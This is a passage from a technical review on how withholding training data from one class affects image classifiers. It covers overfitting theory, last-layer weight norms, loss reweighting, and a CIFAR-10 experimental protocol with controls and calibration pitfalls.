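- Patrone and Kearsley trained networks to tell apart pairs of the digits 1, 2 and 7 at 99 prevalences, from 1% to 99%. They changed the prevalence by weighting the errors on each digit, so the number of examples never changed. In theory, each picture should switch from one digit to the other exactly once as the prevalence rises. The networks occasionally switched back and forth.
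- Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, studied a training method that adds the logarithm of each class's size to its logit, multiplied by a strength. Theory for unlimited data favours a strength of exactly 1. On most of their imbalanced image datasets, another strength gave better average recall.
- *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports that shifting the log-probabilities was not enough to correct a CIFAR-10 classifier. They needed rescaling too, because they were miscalibrated even without label shift.
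- *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008), on picking out quasars from stars, warns that a model trained on 1,000 stars for every quasar does not generally behave as if the prior odds were 1,000 to 1.

In ordinary experiments, the effect of class frequency is also hard to separate from the effect of having few examples. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, deleted examples of the common class until the two classes were equal in size, then trained ensembles of decision trees on what remained. The expected calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.123 on a dataset where about 3,000 training examples were left, and from 0.008 to 0.395 on one with an imbalance ratio of 70, where only about 50 were left.

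Liu attributes the second result mainly to the tiny sample, because a control model trained on a random balanced subset of the same size did just as badly. But the control had the same change in class frequency, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of sample size and frequency. Frequency alone could account for much of the error. After balanced training, a model that could not tell the classes apart would output about 0.5 for every example. Since the rare class makes up 1.4% of the data, the model's calibration error would be nearly 0.49.

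Overconfidence narrows the range of r in which a network looks unsure. Suppose a network follows the formula but then doubles every difference between logits, which squares the odds. For the typical picture, the answer still changes at r = 0.01, but the entropy at both r = 0.1 and r = 0.001 is 0.08 bits, where the formula gives 0.44. The network is confidently right at r = 0.1 and confidently wrong at r = 0.001, so an experiment with widely spaced values of r could miss the uncertain range in between.

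The same overconfidence distorts forecasts made with the formula. An experimenter could use a full-data network's probabilities as estimates of q and calculate what withholding should do to each test picture. A network that doubles the logit differences gives the typical picture a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99. The forecast would then be that the answer changes at r = 0.0001, although the network trained on the thinned data would already be undecided at r = 0.01, with a hundred times as many examples of the withheld class.

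## What having few examples adds: overfitting and lost accuracy

The odds formula describes a network whose probabilities are exactly right for its training data. A network needs far more examples for this than a withheld class usually has left. At r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a network has only 50 pictures of cats to learn from. It can classify all 50 correctly by using details that happen to occur in them but don't help with new cats, such as a patch of carpet. This is overfitting, which means the network does better on its training examples than on new ones. It depends on the number of examples and not on their share, so it would still happen if every other class also had only 50 pictures.

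### Training scores and test scores

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, calculated the effect of overfitting in a simplified problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, scattered around the centre of its class in a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a variance of 1 in every direction. The two centres lie at opposite points, μ and −μ. The classifier gives each example x a score

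f(x) = β·x + β₀

and assigns the example to the smaller class if the score is positive. The vector β, which has length 1, is the direction along which the classifier separates the classes, and β₀ moves the boundary towards one class or the other.

They studied the linear classifier that gets every training example right and leaves the widest possible gap, the margin, between its boundary and the nearest examples. The last layer of a neural network is also a linear classifier, and if it can separate the training data perfectly, ordinary training moves it towards this solution.

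With many dimensions per training example, the training data can usually be separated perfectly even if the classes overlap. Each training example deviates randomly from its class centre, and in thousands of dimensions any two deviations are nearly at right angles. Adding a little of one example's deviation to β therefore raises that example's score and hardly changes the others. A new example has a different deviation, so its score gets no such boost.

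Lyu and colleagues proved how this affects the scores when both d and n, the number of training examples, are very large. The scores of new examples, counted as positive on the correct side, follow a bell curve. The training scores follow the same curve, except that every score below the margin is pushed up to it. The average square of these pushes equals (1 − ρ²) × d/n, where ρ measures how closely β points along the true difference between the classes (1 is perfect alignment). For a given d/n, larger pushes therefore mean that β is less well aligned with that difference.

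All the training examples share this budget, so large pushes for a few examples use little of it. The margin is therefore widest when the boundary moves towards the smaller class. Most examples of the larger class then need no push, while those of the smaller class need larger ones. At the best position, the pushes add up to the same total in each class. With 1,500 examples in the smaller class and 8,500 in the larger, the average push is 5.7 times as large in the smaller class, and new examples get no push.

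Those are the class sizes in the main simulation, which had n = 10,000, d = 4,000, a minority share of 0.15 and centres 1.75 from the midpoint. More than half of the smaller class's training scores had been pushed up to the margin. Solving the theory's equations for these settings gives 61% for the smaller class and 18% for the larger. The equations also show how much of the error comes from the class share and how much from overfitting:

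| Training data | Error on new examples of the smaller class | Error on new examples of the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, equal shares | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Unlimited, minority share 0.15 | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 examples, equal shares | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 examples, minority share 0.15 | 25.1% | 3.1% |

The second row follows from the odds formula. The lower share raises the smaller class's error from 4.0% to 10.5%, and overfitting raises it further, to 25.1%. Overfitting harms both classes equally when their shares are equal, but harms the smaller class more when they are not. In the theory, the smaller class's error approaches 100% as its share approaches zero. If n grows while d stays fixed, perfect separation eventually becomes impossible, and the gap between training and test scores shrinks towards zero.

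Much of the smaller class's lost accuracy comes from the position of the boundary. Moving the boundary back until the two classes have equal error rates, with β unchanged, gives an error rate of about 10.3% for each. This is close to the 9.5% that the same number of examples would give if split equally between the classes, so the classifier had learned a fairly good direction even though it misclassified a quarter of the smaller class. However, Lyu and colleagues also proved that if the classes differ too little for the number of examples available, no position of the boundary does better than guessing.

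They checked the shape of the score distributions on three real datasets:

- **Cells:** 953 blood cells of two types, each described by the activity of 2,000 genes, with a minority share of 0.2.
- **Images:** 555 CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs and deer, with a deer share of 0.1. A trained network had reduced each picture to 512 numbers.
- **Text:** 6,377 film reviews, of which 2% were negative. A language model had reduced each one to 768 numbers.

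In all three, the training scores fitted a bell curve cut off at the margin, and test accuracy was worse for the smaller class. But only the last layer was trained on the imbalanced data. The image network had already trained on the complete CIFAR-10 training set, including 5,000 deer, so the test with about 55 deer shows only how scarcity affects the last layer. In a withholding experiment, the earlier layers also have few examples of the withheld class to learn from, and the theory does not cover that case.

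### Falling recall with steady precision

Li, Kamnitsas and Glocker (2019), in *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance*, found a similar pattern in networks whose layers were all trained on scarce data. The networks performed segmentation, labelling every point of a medical scan as tumour core or background. Tumour points are much rarer than background points. They trained the same design of network on fewer and fewer patients' scans and tested each version on 95 others. Removing whole scans reduces the number of examples of both tumour and background, but keeps the tumour's share of the data about the same.

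| Training scans | Recall for tumour | Precision for tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 38 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 19 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

Recall fell by about a third, but precision fell by only 0.05. The networks missed more and more of the tumour, while the points they marked as tumour were nearly as likely to be correct as before. A user who reviewed only those points would hardly notice the decline, because most of the new errors were among the points marked as background.

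Li and colleagues also compared the scores before the softmax step on training and test scans. The scores for background points were similar on both. The scores for tumour points were shifted towards the decision boundary on test scans, and sometimes across it, and this shift tended to be larger when there was less training data.

Their explanation is that background varies so much that a network can fit it only with general-purpose filters, which also work on new scans. A few small tumours are easier to memorise with filters tailored to each one. Such a filter responds most strongly to an exact match, so a new tumour gets a weaker response and a lower score. They did not test this explanation directly, but one result suggests that tumour's low frequency was not the main problem. Raising the weight of tumour examples in training from 50% to 80% should have helped if the network had simply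 seen too little tumour relative to background, but with ten scans it reduced recall from 0.43 to 0.38.

### The order in which a network learns the classes

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked the accuracy on each class while training fully connected networks with two to six hidden layers. They used 30 two-class tabular datasets with imbalance ratios from about 2 to 129 and, for comparison, three balanced datasets they made from measurements of iris flowers. On the balanced datasets, the networks learned both classes at about the same rate and reached 100% training accuracy on each within 20 epochs (passes through the data).

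On the imbalanced datasets, accuracy on the larger class reached at least 99% within three epochs. Accuracy on the smaller class usually fell to zero at first, because the networks assigned nearly everything to the larger class, and then rose until the networks fitted almost all the training examples of both classes. But on new examples, accuracy was generally much lower on the smaller class than on the larger one, and the gap tended to be wider at higher imbalance ratios.

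The difficulty of telling the classes apart mattered as well as the imbalance. One dataset of computer-network attacks has an imbalance ratio of about 100 and only about 22 examples of its smaller class, but the two classes are very well separated, so the network learned both at the same rate and classified new examples of both well. A network may therefore still classify a withheld class well at a very small r if that class looks like nothing else in the dataset, as the odds formula also predicts.

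Two other datasets give more direct evidence of the effect of the number of examples. A mammography dataset has a ratio of 42 and about 260 examples of its smaller class, while a dataset of proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* has a ratio of 39 and only 7 examples. The overlap between classes is about the same in both, but only the *E. coli* network went through the early phase in which it ignored the smaller class. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the datasets differ in many other ways and, with a fifth of each held out for testing, only one or two of the seven *E. coli* examples could have been in the test set.

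Mustapha and colleagues also repeated random examples of the smaller class until the classes were balanced. Accuracy on that class improved but remained poor on the most imbalanced datasets, and accuracy on the larger class usually fell somewhat. Copying examples restores a class's share of the training data but adds no information about what the class looks like. The networks in this test also stopped training earlier than the others, so the copies may not explain the whole difference.

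### Class size and the last layer

Earlier researchers looked for the damage in the last layer's weights. That layer has a vector of weights for each class, and the class's logit is the dot product of that vector and the features that earlier layers extract from the picture. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* that classes with more training pictures tend to get weight vectors of larger magnitude.

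A longer class vector produces larger logits. Suppose a picture's feature vector has length 10, and its cosine is 0.6 with a rare class's vector and 0.5 with a common class's vector. If both class vectors have length 1, the logits are 6 and 5, and the rare class gets a probability of 0.73. If the common class's vector has length 1.5, its logit is 7.5 and it gets a probability of 0.82, although the picture matches the rare class better. The extra length multiplies the common class's logit, whereas the odds formula shifts the withheld class's logit by the same amount for every picture.

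Kang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 pictures each. They then retrained only the last layer, showing it every class equally often. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Training pictures per class | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 65.9% | 61.5% |
| 20 to 100 | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| Fewer than 20 | 7.7% | 27.0% |

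Retraining the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the smallest classes, so the earlier layers had extracted useful features of those classes that the original last layer did not use well. Accuracy was still more than 34 points higher on the largest classes than on the smallest, probably in large part because the smallest classes had few examples. On iNaturalist 2018, a set of pictures of 8,142 species, dividing each class's weight vector by a power of its length was enough to give about the same accuracy for classes of every size.

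*Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) still attributes the bias towards common classes to those classes' longer weight vectors, and still lists retraining and rescaling the last layer among the standard remedies.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) simplified a network by treating the last layer's weights and each training example's features as quantities that training can set freely, within limits on their size. For a dataset with several small classes of equal size, the model predicts that those classes' weight vectors move closer together as the imbalance ratio grows. Above some finite ratio the vectors become identical, and the network gives all the small classes equal probabilities whatever the picture shows. They called this minority collapse and confirmed it in image networks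 trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In some cases the ratio had to be extreme. ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with seven large classes, collapsed fully only at a ratio of 5,000, which leaves one picture in each small class.

Minority collapse needs at least two small classes, so it can't happen in this form when an experimenter withholds data from just one. Collapse would also produce visible uncertainty. If a collapsed network gave nearly all the probability to three small classes, each would get about a third, and the entropy of its prediction would be about 1.58 bits.

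In another experiment, more relevant to a single withheld class, Fang and colleagues kept five pictures in each small CIFAR-10 class (six for Fashion-MNIST) and multiplied the size of the large classes by 1,000. Accuracy on new pictures of the small classes fell, in some cases below 10%, because the networks assigned many of them to the large classes. The number of pictures in the small classes had not changed, so their lower share must have caused the loss. A withholding experiment combines this harm with the harm from overfitting.

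Repeating pictures of the small classes helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST with a ratio of 1,000, the best repetition rate tried raised accuracy on the small classes from 15% to 41% in one network but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in another. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, give one reason such methods often disappoint. Once a network fits every training example perfectly, the loss is near zero whatever weight each class has, so reweighting or repeating examples hardly changes the result.

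Their analysis, which extends to more than two classes, also shows that random variation among the other classes' examples dominates the weight vector of a small class. This happens because the vector is roughly a weighted sum of all the training examples, with positive weights for the class's own examples and negative weights for the rest, and a small class contributes few examples of its own.

### What overfitting predicts for confidence

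Overfitting should also make some of the errors confident. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, ordinary training can always lower the loss by scaling up the weights, which multiplies every score by the same factor. Suppose a new example of the smaller class gets a score of −0.5, just on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.62, with an entropy of 0.96 bits. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that probability to 0.993 and lowers the entropy to 0.06 bits.

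In the simulated problem with 1,500 and 8,500 examples, multiplying the scores by 10 gives every training example a probability of at least 0.9999 for the correct class, as a network trained to near-zero loss might do. In the theory, 51% of the errors on new examples of the smaller class then have a confidence of 0.99 or more. For an ideal classifier with unlimited data and the same class shares, the figure would be 5%. Most of these confident errors therefore come from overfitting, not from the low class share.

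The smaller class would still look more uncertain on average, with confidence below 0.99 for 29% of its new examples, compared with 7% in the larger class. But a user who checked only predictions with confidence below 0.99 would miss half of the errors on the smaller class. The factor of 10 is only an illustration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and stopping training early keep the factor down, and longer training raises it.

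Lyu and colleagues measured calibration in the same kind of simulated data, with the length of β fixed at 1 to prevent this inflation. They also moved the boundary to equalise the two classes' errors. The probabilities still became more inflated as the minority share fell, and the same happened on the film reviews. They proved that the mean squared error of the probabilities rises as the share falls, but they have only experimental evidence that calibration error does too.

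A deep ensemble might not detect these errors either. When a linear classifier can separate the data, only one solution has the widest margin. Five last layers trained for long enough on the same features and examples would therefore end up with nearly the same boundary, whatever their starting weights, and make the same mistakes. Any disagreement about a withheld class would have to come from differences in the features that the networks' earlier layers learned.

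## Designing a withholding experiment

An ordinary withholding experiment reduces both the number of examples in a class and the class's share of the training data. Whether the results can separate the effects of these two changes depends on which pictures the experimenter deletes, what they hold constant, and how they train the networks.

### Which classes to thin

The simplest design removes training examples from one class and leaves the others complete, as Aimone and colleagues did. With ten equal classes, this leaves at least 90% of the training set for learning general features such as edges and textures. But the result holds only for that class, because the effect depends on how closely it resembles the class most like it.

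Reducing the training data for several classes by the same factor gives more test pictures of scarce classes per training run. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) calls this step imbalance and describes it by the share of classes that are scarce and the imbalance ratio.

When an experiment thins several classes at once, the thinned classes affect one another. Keeping a fraction r of a class's examples multiplies the odds of that class against a complete one by r, but the odds between two equally thinned classes stay the same. For example, cutting both cats and dogs to a tenth does not change the odds that an ambiguous picture shows a cat rather than a dog. Ando (2018), in *Weak-supervision for Deep Representation Learning under Class Imbalance*, removed 80% of the pictures from four CIFAR-10 classes and chose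 a new random four for each of ten repetitions. Some of those draws would thin a class together with its lookalike and others would not, so the averages combine both cases.

A third option is a gradual long tail, in which every class has a different size. Buda and colleagues used a linear version, where the sizes fall in equal steps. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) uses an exponential version, where each class is smaller than the last by the same factor. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, both run from 5,000 pictures to 50, but eight classes keep more than 1,000 pictures in the linear version and only four in the exponential one.

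Long-tailed datasets look more like data collected in the real world, but they tie a class's size to its identity. If airplanes always get 5,000 pictures and trucks always get 50, a difference in the network's results on the two classes could come from the number of pictures or from what airplanes and trucks look like. To separate these effects, the experimenter has to shuffle the sizes among the classes and repeat the runs.

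### Thinning the class or enlarging the others

An experimenter can also make a class rare by adding pictures of the other classes instead of deleting any of its own. Any change in the results for that class then can't come from having fewer examples of it. In practice, the experimenter cuts every class to the size of the smallest for the balanced version, then restores the larger classes for the imbalanced one.

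Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, used both approaches. In one task, networks predicted which of three proteins binds to a stretch of RNA. The rarest protein had 816 training sequences in the balanced version and 825 in the imbalanced one, while the number for the most common protein grew about tenfold. In the other task, networks identified four types of bone marrow cell. The number of training cells fell from 2,673 to 587 for the rarest type and grew for the other three.

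The second task has a retained fraction of 0.22, but the most common cell type had 7,444 cells in one of the random splits, so the imbalance ratio was 12.7. The odds formula uses the imbalance ratio, so an experimenter who used r = 0.22 would expect the odds against the most common type to fall by a factor of 4.6 instead of 12.7.

Deletion also shrinks the whole training set. Thinning one of ten classes to r = 0.1 removes 9% of the data, but thinning one of two classes removes 45%. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, suspected that differences in total training set size caused an unexpected result with cats and dogs.

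The experimenter can keep the training set the same size by replacing the withheld pictures with pictures of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, this means starting with 4,500 pictures per class and keeping 500 of each in reserve. At r = 0.1, the other nine classes grow to 4,950 each, which lowers the withheld class's odds by a factor of 11 instead of 10. With one class in ten, replacing the pictures corrects a small drop in the total but adds this small change in the odds, so it is hardly worth doing. It makes more sense with two or three classes.

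### Keeping some examples or none

At r = 0, the withheld class's label never appears in training, so the network's recall on that class is zero or nearly zero. The experiment can then test only whether the network is less confident on that class's images than on others. This is the problem of detecting an unknown class, and the results may not carry over to a class with 50 examples, which the network has partly learned. The last layer should keep its tenth output at r = 0 so the maximum entropy is the same at every r.

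| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Thin one class | The combined effect of withholding on that class | Whether frequency or scarcity caused it, or whether it holds for other classes |
| Thin several classes equally | The average effect on scarce classes, and confusion among them | The effect on a class whose rivals are all complete |
| Gradual long tail | How a method copes with realistic data | The effect of size alone, unless the sizes rotate among the classes |
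| Enlarge the other classes | The effect of lower frequency with the class's examples fixed | The effect of having fewer examples |
| Thin every class equally | The effect of fewer examples with frequencies fixed | The effect of scarcity in one class when the others are complete |
| Remove the class | Whether the network is unsure about an unknown class | Anything about a class it has partly learned |

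### What Buda and colleagues found, and what has changed since

Buda and colleagues were the first to systematically study these designs for convolutional networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained every network for the same number of steps and tested on a fixed, balanced set. Imbalance reduced performance on all three datasets, and the harm grew with the scale of the task. They also trained networks on balanced sets with as many pictures in total as the imbalanced ones, and concluded that having fewer training pictures could not explain the drop in performance.

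Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For one class, this is the chance that a random picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random picture of another class. When one class is thinned, the odds formula lowers its probability for every picture but keeps the pictures in the same order. A change in frequency alone therefore leaves that class's AUC unchanged. A fall in AUC shows that the network has become worse at telling the class apart, so AUC is useful alongside recall in a withholding test.

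The study used the test set to choose the best CIFAR-10 run, which inflates the reported scores, probably most where scores vary most between runs.

In one comparison of remedies for class imbalance, repeating pictures from the small classes until all classes were the same size worked best in almost every setting, with no sign of overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later found that specialised methods give almost no benefit once the ordinary training settings are well tuned.

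They also found that those settings matter more when the data are imbalanced. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, batch size (the number of pictures per training step) made little difference on balanced data but a large one on very imbalanced data, where small batches did best. Accuracy on the small classes rose with network size up to about 20 million weights and then fell, whereas accuracy on balanced data kept rising. Across a dozen network designs, accuracy on balanced data was only weakly correlated with accuracy on imbalanced data (0.14). The size of a withholding effect therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and a result from one network may not transfer to another.

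### Controls

The experimenter should fix a balanced test set before thinning any data. Saran and colleagues did this, and also removed duplicate sequences so that no test item could appear in training. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, which gives a recall of 50% a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Thinning the test set to r = 0.02 as well would leave 20 pictures and raise the standard error to 11 points.

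Withholding each class in turn shows how much the result depends on the class. If the budget allows only three, the experimenter can look at the errors of a network trained on all the data and choose the class it confuses most, the one it confuses least, and one in between. The experimenter has to choose them before seeing any withholding results.

Each condition also needs several runs with different random seeds. The seed should change both the starting weights and which pictures stay in the training set, because a particular sample of 100 cat pictures may be unusually good or bad for training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs and reached 80% to 85% accuracy. On average, only 78% of otherwise identical networks with different seeds agreed on the label of a test picture.

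All networks should train for the same number of steps. With batches of 100, one pass through CIFAR-10 takes 500 steps. If the experimenter thins every class to r = 0.02, a pass takes 10 steps, so 100 passes would give that network 1,000 steps instead of 50,000. With equal steps, however, the thinned network sees each picture 5,000 times and has more chance to overfit. The experimenter can save each network at several points in training to check whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

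When to stop training matters even more, because networks learn large classes first. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on two MNIST digits with 100 pictures each and two with 10 each. The network separated the two large classes by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes only at step 183. An experimenter who stopped at step 100 would attribute an error to the shortage of data when another 100 steps would have removed it.

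The usual stopping rules make this worse. Mustapha and colleagues observed that the overall training loss mostly follows the loss on the larger class, so it can level off while the network is still learning the smaller one. Saran and colleagues stopped training most of their networks when the loss on a validation set stopped improving, and for the imbalanced data that set had the same altered mix of classes as the training set.

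Stopping training at a target training accuracy has a similar flaw. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, trained every network on wildlife photographs until it reached 97% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.1, a network could reach that target while getting every picture of the withheld class wrong, because the class is only 1.1% of the data. This rule may have caused some of the accuracy loss they saw for rare species in imbalanced data. Training for a fixed number of steps avoids the problem, as does early stopping on a balanced validation set.

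The last control shrinks every class by the same factor. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses a version of it that keeps half or a quarter of the training and validation images, with the same class proportions and an unchanged test set. Ando ran this control alongside the imbalanced condition. With 1,000 pictures in every class, average recall was 0.85. With 1,000 pictures in four classes and 5,000 in the other six, recall on the four small classes was 0.79, and their precision was 0.92 instead of 0.86. The small classes had 1,000 pictures each in both conditions, so the extra pictures in the other classes caused the six-point loss in recall. Ando's network started from weights learned on a larger dataset, and Ando notes that the gap would be much wider without them.

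### A two-by-two design that separates the mechanisms

Weighting the loss changes a class's effective frequency without changing its number of examples. Training normally counts the loss on every picture equally. If the loss on each cat counts only a tenth as much, the ideal probabilities are the same as if the experimenter had deleted nine tenths of the cats. If the experimenter does delete nine tenths of the cats but counts the loss on each remaining one ten times, the ideal probabilities return to their full-data values.

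Crossing the two changes gives four kinds of training run:

| | Frequency as in the full data | Frequency cut by the factor r |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 pictures of the class | Full data, no weights | Full data, class weighted by r |
| Only 5,000 × r pictures | Thinned class, weighted by 1/r | Thinned class, no weights |

The bottom right cell is the ordinary withholding experiment. Differences between the columns measure the effect of frequency, and differences between the rows measure the effect of having few examples. If the odds formula fully explained the effect of withholding, the two rows would give the same results. The gap between the columns may be larger in the row with few examples, which would mean that a lower frequency does more harm when examples are scarce.

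This reading of the table is an inference from the odds formula, but Byrd and Lipton have run all four cells on cats and dogs. They measured the share of test pictures assigned to each class, not confidence or entropy. They weighted one class down by factors of up to 256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded until the share of pictures classified as dogs no longer depended on them. Deleting pictures of one class did shift the predictions towards the other, and weighting the complete class down by the same factor (equivalent to weighting the thinned class up by 1/r) did not restore the balance.

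In networks trained for that long, the two cells in each row of the table end up alike, because loss weights no longer reproduce the effect of class frequency once a network fits all its training data. Frequency still has an effect apart from scarcity, since Ando's small classes lost recall when only the other classes grew.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why the effect of weights fades. Ordinary training approaches the boundary with the widest margin, and the position of that boundary depends on the nearest examples, whatever their weights. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and adds that weights need regularisation, a limit on how closely the network fits the data, to have any effect.

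Regularisation does not reliably restore the effect of loss weights. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, weight decay restored part of the effect and dropout did not. Vo repeated the experiment with three seeds and found that the effect had disappeared after about 230 passes through the training data. Weight decay restored some of it when both classes were complete, but made no difference when one class had been thinned. Loss weighting is therefore most likely to fail in the condition where the class with few examples is weighted up.

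An experimenter can check whether the weights worked by comparing the full-data networks trained with and without them. At r = 0.1, the withheld class's logit, relative to the other logits, should be 2.3 lower in the network with weights, according to the formula. If the measured shift is close to zero, the weights no longer have their intended effect, and the design can't separate the two mechanisms at that point in training. The shift may still be present in an earlier saved copy of the network.

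Removing real pictures is a more reliable way to change a class's frequency than weighting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared the two methods for small groups of examples within a dataset. As the networks grew, errors on the worst group rose with weighting but fell with deletion of examples from the larger groups. A withholding experiment can also change frequency by removing pictures, using Ando's three conditions. Going from full data to equal thinning reduces the class's number of examples but not its frequency, and going from there to one thinned class reduces its frequency while its number of examples stays the same. Neither step isolates one variable perfectly, because the amount of data for the other classes also changes. The missing fourth condition, 5,000 cats at a tenth of the usual frequency, would need 50,000 pictures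 of every other class, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 of each.

### A protocol for CIFAR-10

The protocol below tests r = 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0, which leave 5,000, 2,500, 500, 100 and 0 pictures of the withheld class.

1. Set aside the official 10,000 test pictures and use them only for the final results.
2. Choose one network design with random starting weights and no pre-training. Set the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation (random flips and crops) on balanced data, with 500 training pictures of each class held out as a validation set. Then keep these settings for every run, and put the held-out pictures back.
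3. For each of five seeds, shuffle the pictures within each class and keep the first 5,000 × r of the class to be thinned. The 100 pictures at r = 0.02 are then always among the 500 at r = 0.1, so neighbouring values of r differ only by the pictures added.
4. Train every network for 50,000 steps with batches of 100, without early stopping. Keep ten outputs in the last layer, even at r = 0.
5. Save the logits for all test pictures after 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps, so that any uncertainty score can be computed later.
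6. Run the controls: equal thinning of all classes at r = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the two weighted cells at r = 0.1.
7. Compare each thinned network with the full-data network of the same seed. Report the ten classes separately as well as their average, with the spread between seeds.

| Runs | Conditions | Networks with five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 1 | 5 |
| One class thinned, ten classes × four values of r | 40 | 200 |
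| All classes thinned equally | 3 | 15 |
| Full data, one class weighted by 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| One class at r = 0.1, weighted by 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 64 | 320 |

Withholding three classes instead of ten reduces the total to 110. The weighted cells go no lower than r = 0.1 because smaller values make training unstable. At r = 0.02, about 80% of the batches would contain no picture of the withheld class, and most of the rest would contain a single one, with a weight of 50.

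The five networks per condition don't form a standard deep ensemble, because each was trained on a different selection of examples from the withheld class. Testing ensembles would take five networks for each selection, which would raise the total for the first two rows of the table from 205 networks to 1,025.

Because the settings come from balanced data, the results describe a network that nobody has adjusted for imbalance. This suits a test of what happens when a shortage goes unnoticed, but comparing these networks with a method tuned for imbalance would be unfair.

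### Common faults and their symptoms

Most design faults leave a recognisable mark on the results:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The test set is thinned like the training set | Recall on the withheld class jumps between seeds, and calibration looks good even where recall on a balanced test set would be poor |
| Training stops on overall accuracy, or on loss over the thinned mix | Recall on the withheld class is near zero, then climbs steeply if training continues |
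| Only one run per condition | Recall goes up and down as r falls, for example higher at r = 0.5 than at r = 1 |
| Only one class withheld | The effect shrinks or disappears when someone repeats the test with another class |
| Equal passes through the data instead of equal steps | The equally thinned networks do badly even on their own training pictures |
| Pre-training on pictures that include the withheld class | Recall barely falls even at r = 0.02 |
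| Loss weights that have worn off | Weighted and unweighted networks give the same probabilities |
| Values of r too far apart | Recall falls from high to near zero between two neighbouring values, with no rise in entropy at either |

Choosing settings or stopping points on the test set makes the scores slightly too good, but they usually still look normal. Only checking the experiment's code or records, or testing the network on fresh pictures, will reveal the fault.

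## Choosing the uncertainty score and the test items to average over

The CIFAR-10 protocol saves the logits for every test picture, but the experimenter still has to choose which score to average and over which pictures. Either choice can reverse the conclusion about the withheld class. Researchers often make such choices by convention. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) asked the organisers of 138 biomedical image-analysis competitions why they had chosen their metrics, and in 24% of the competitions the reason was common practice.

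### Grouping by true class or by predicted class

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of the withheld class. The network classifies 600 of them correctly with a confidence of 0.7 and assigns the other 400 to other classes with a confidence of 0.9. It also assigns 20 pictures of other classes to the withheld class with a confidence of 0.7.

| Grouping | Pictures in the group | Average confidence | Share correct | Result |
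|---|---|---|---|---|
| By true class | The 1,000 that belong to the withheld class | 0.78 | 0.60 (recall) | Overconfident by 0.18 |
| By predicted class | The 620 that the network assigns to it | 0.70 | 0.97 (precision) | Underconfident by 0.27 |

One paper could therefore call this network overconfident on rare classes while another called it underconfident, and both would be right. The descriptions would differ because the 400 errors count towards the withheld class only when the experimenter groups test items by true class.

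Grouping by predicted class counts each error against the class the network wrongly chose. Suppose the network labelled all 400 misclassified pictures as dogs, and also recognised 980 real dogs with a confidence of 0.95. The dog group then has 1,380 pictures, an average confidence of 0.94 and a precision of 0.71. Dog looks badly overconfident, although the network trained on every dog picture. If the 400 errors were spread evenly over nine classes, each would receive about 44, and its precision would fall by only about four points, which an experimenter could easily overlook.

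Some papers measure the probability the network gives the rare class instead of its confidence in its answer. If the network gave the rare class a probability of 0.05 on each of the 400 pictures it got wrong, the average over all 1,000 would be 0.44. A paper could report that the network underestimates the probability of the rare class on the same pictures where it is overconfident in its answers.

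The averages also hide this network's most serious problem, which is that it is more confident when it is wrong about the withheld class than when it is right. A user who had a person check every prediction with confidence below 0.8 would have the 600 right answers checked and accept the 400 wrong ones.

A user who wants to know whether to trust the answer "cat" needs the test items grouped by predicted class. A withholding experiment usually tests whether the network will give a warning when it is shown a cat, which requires grouping by true class.

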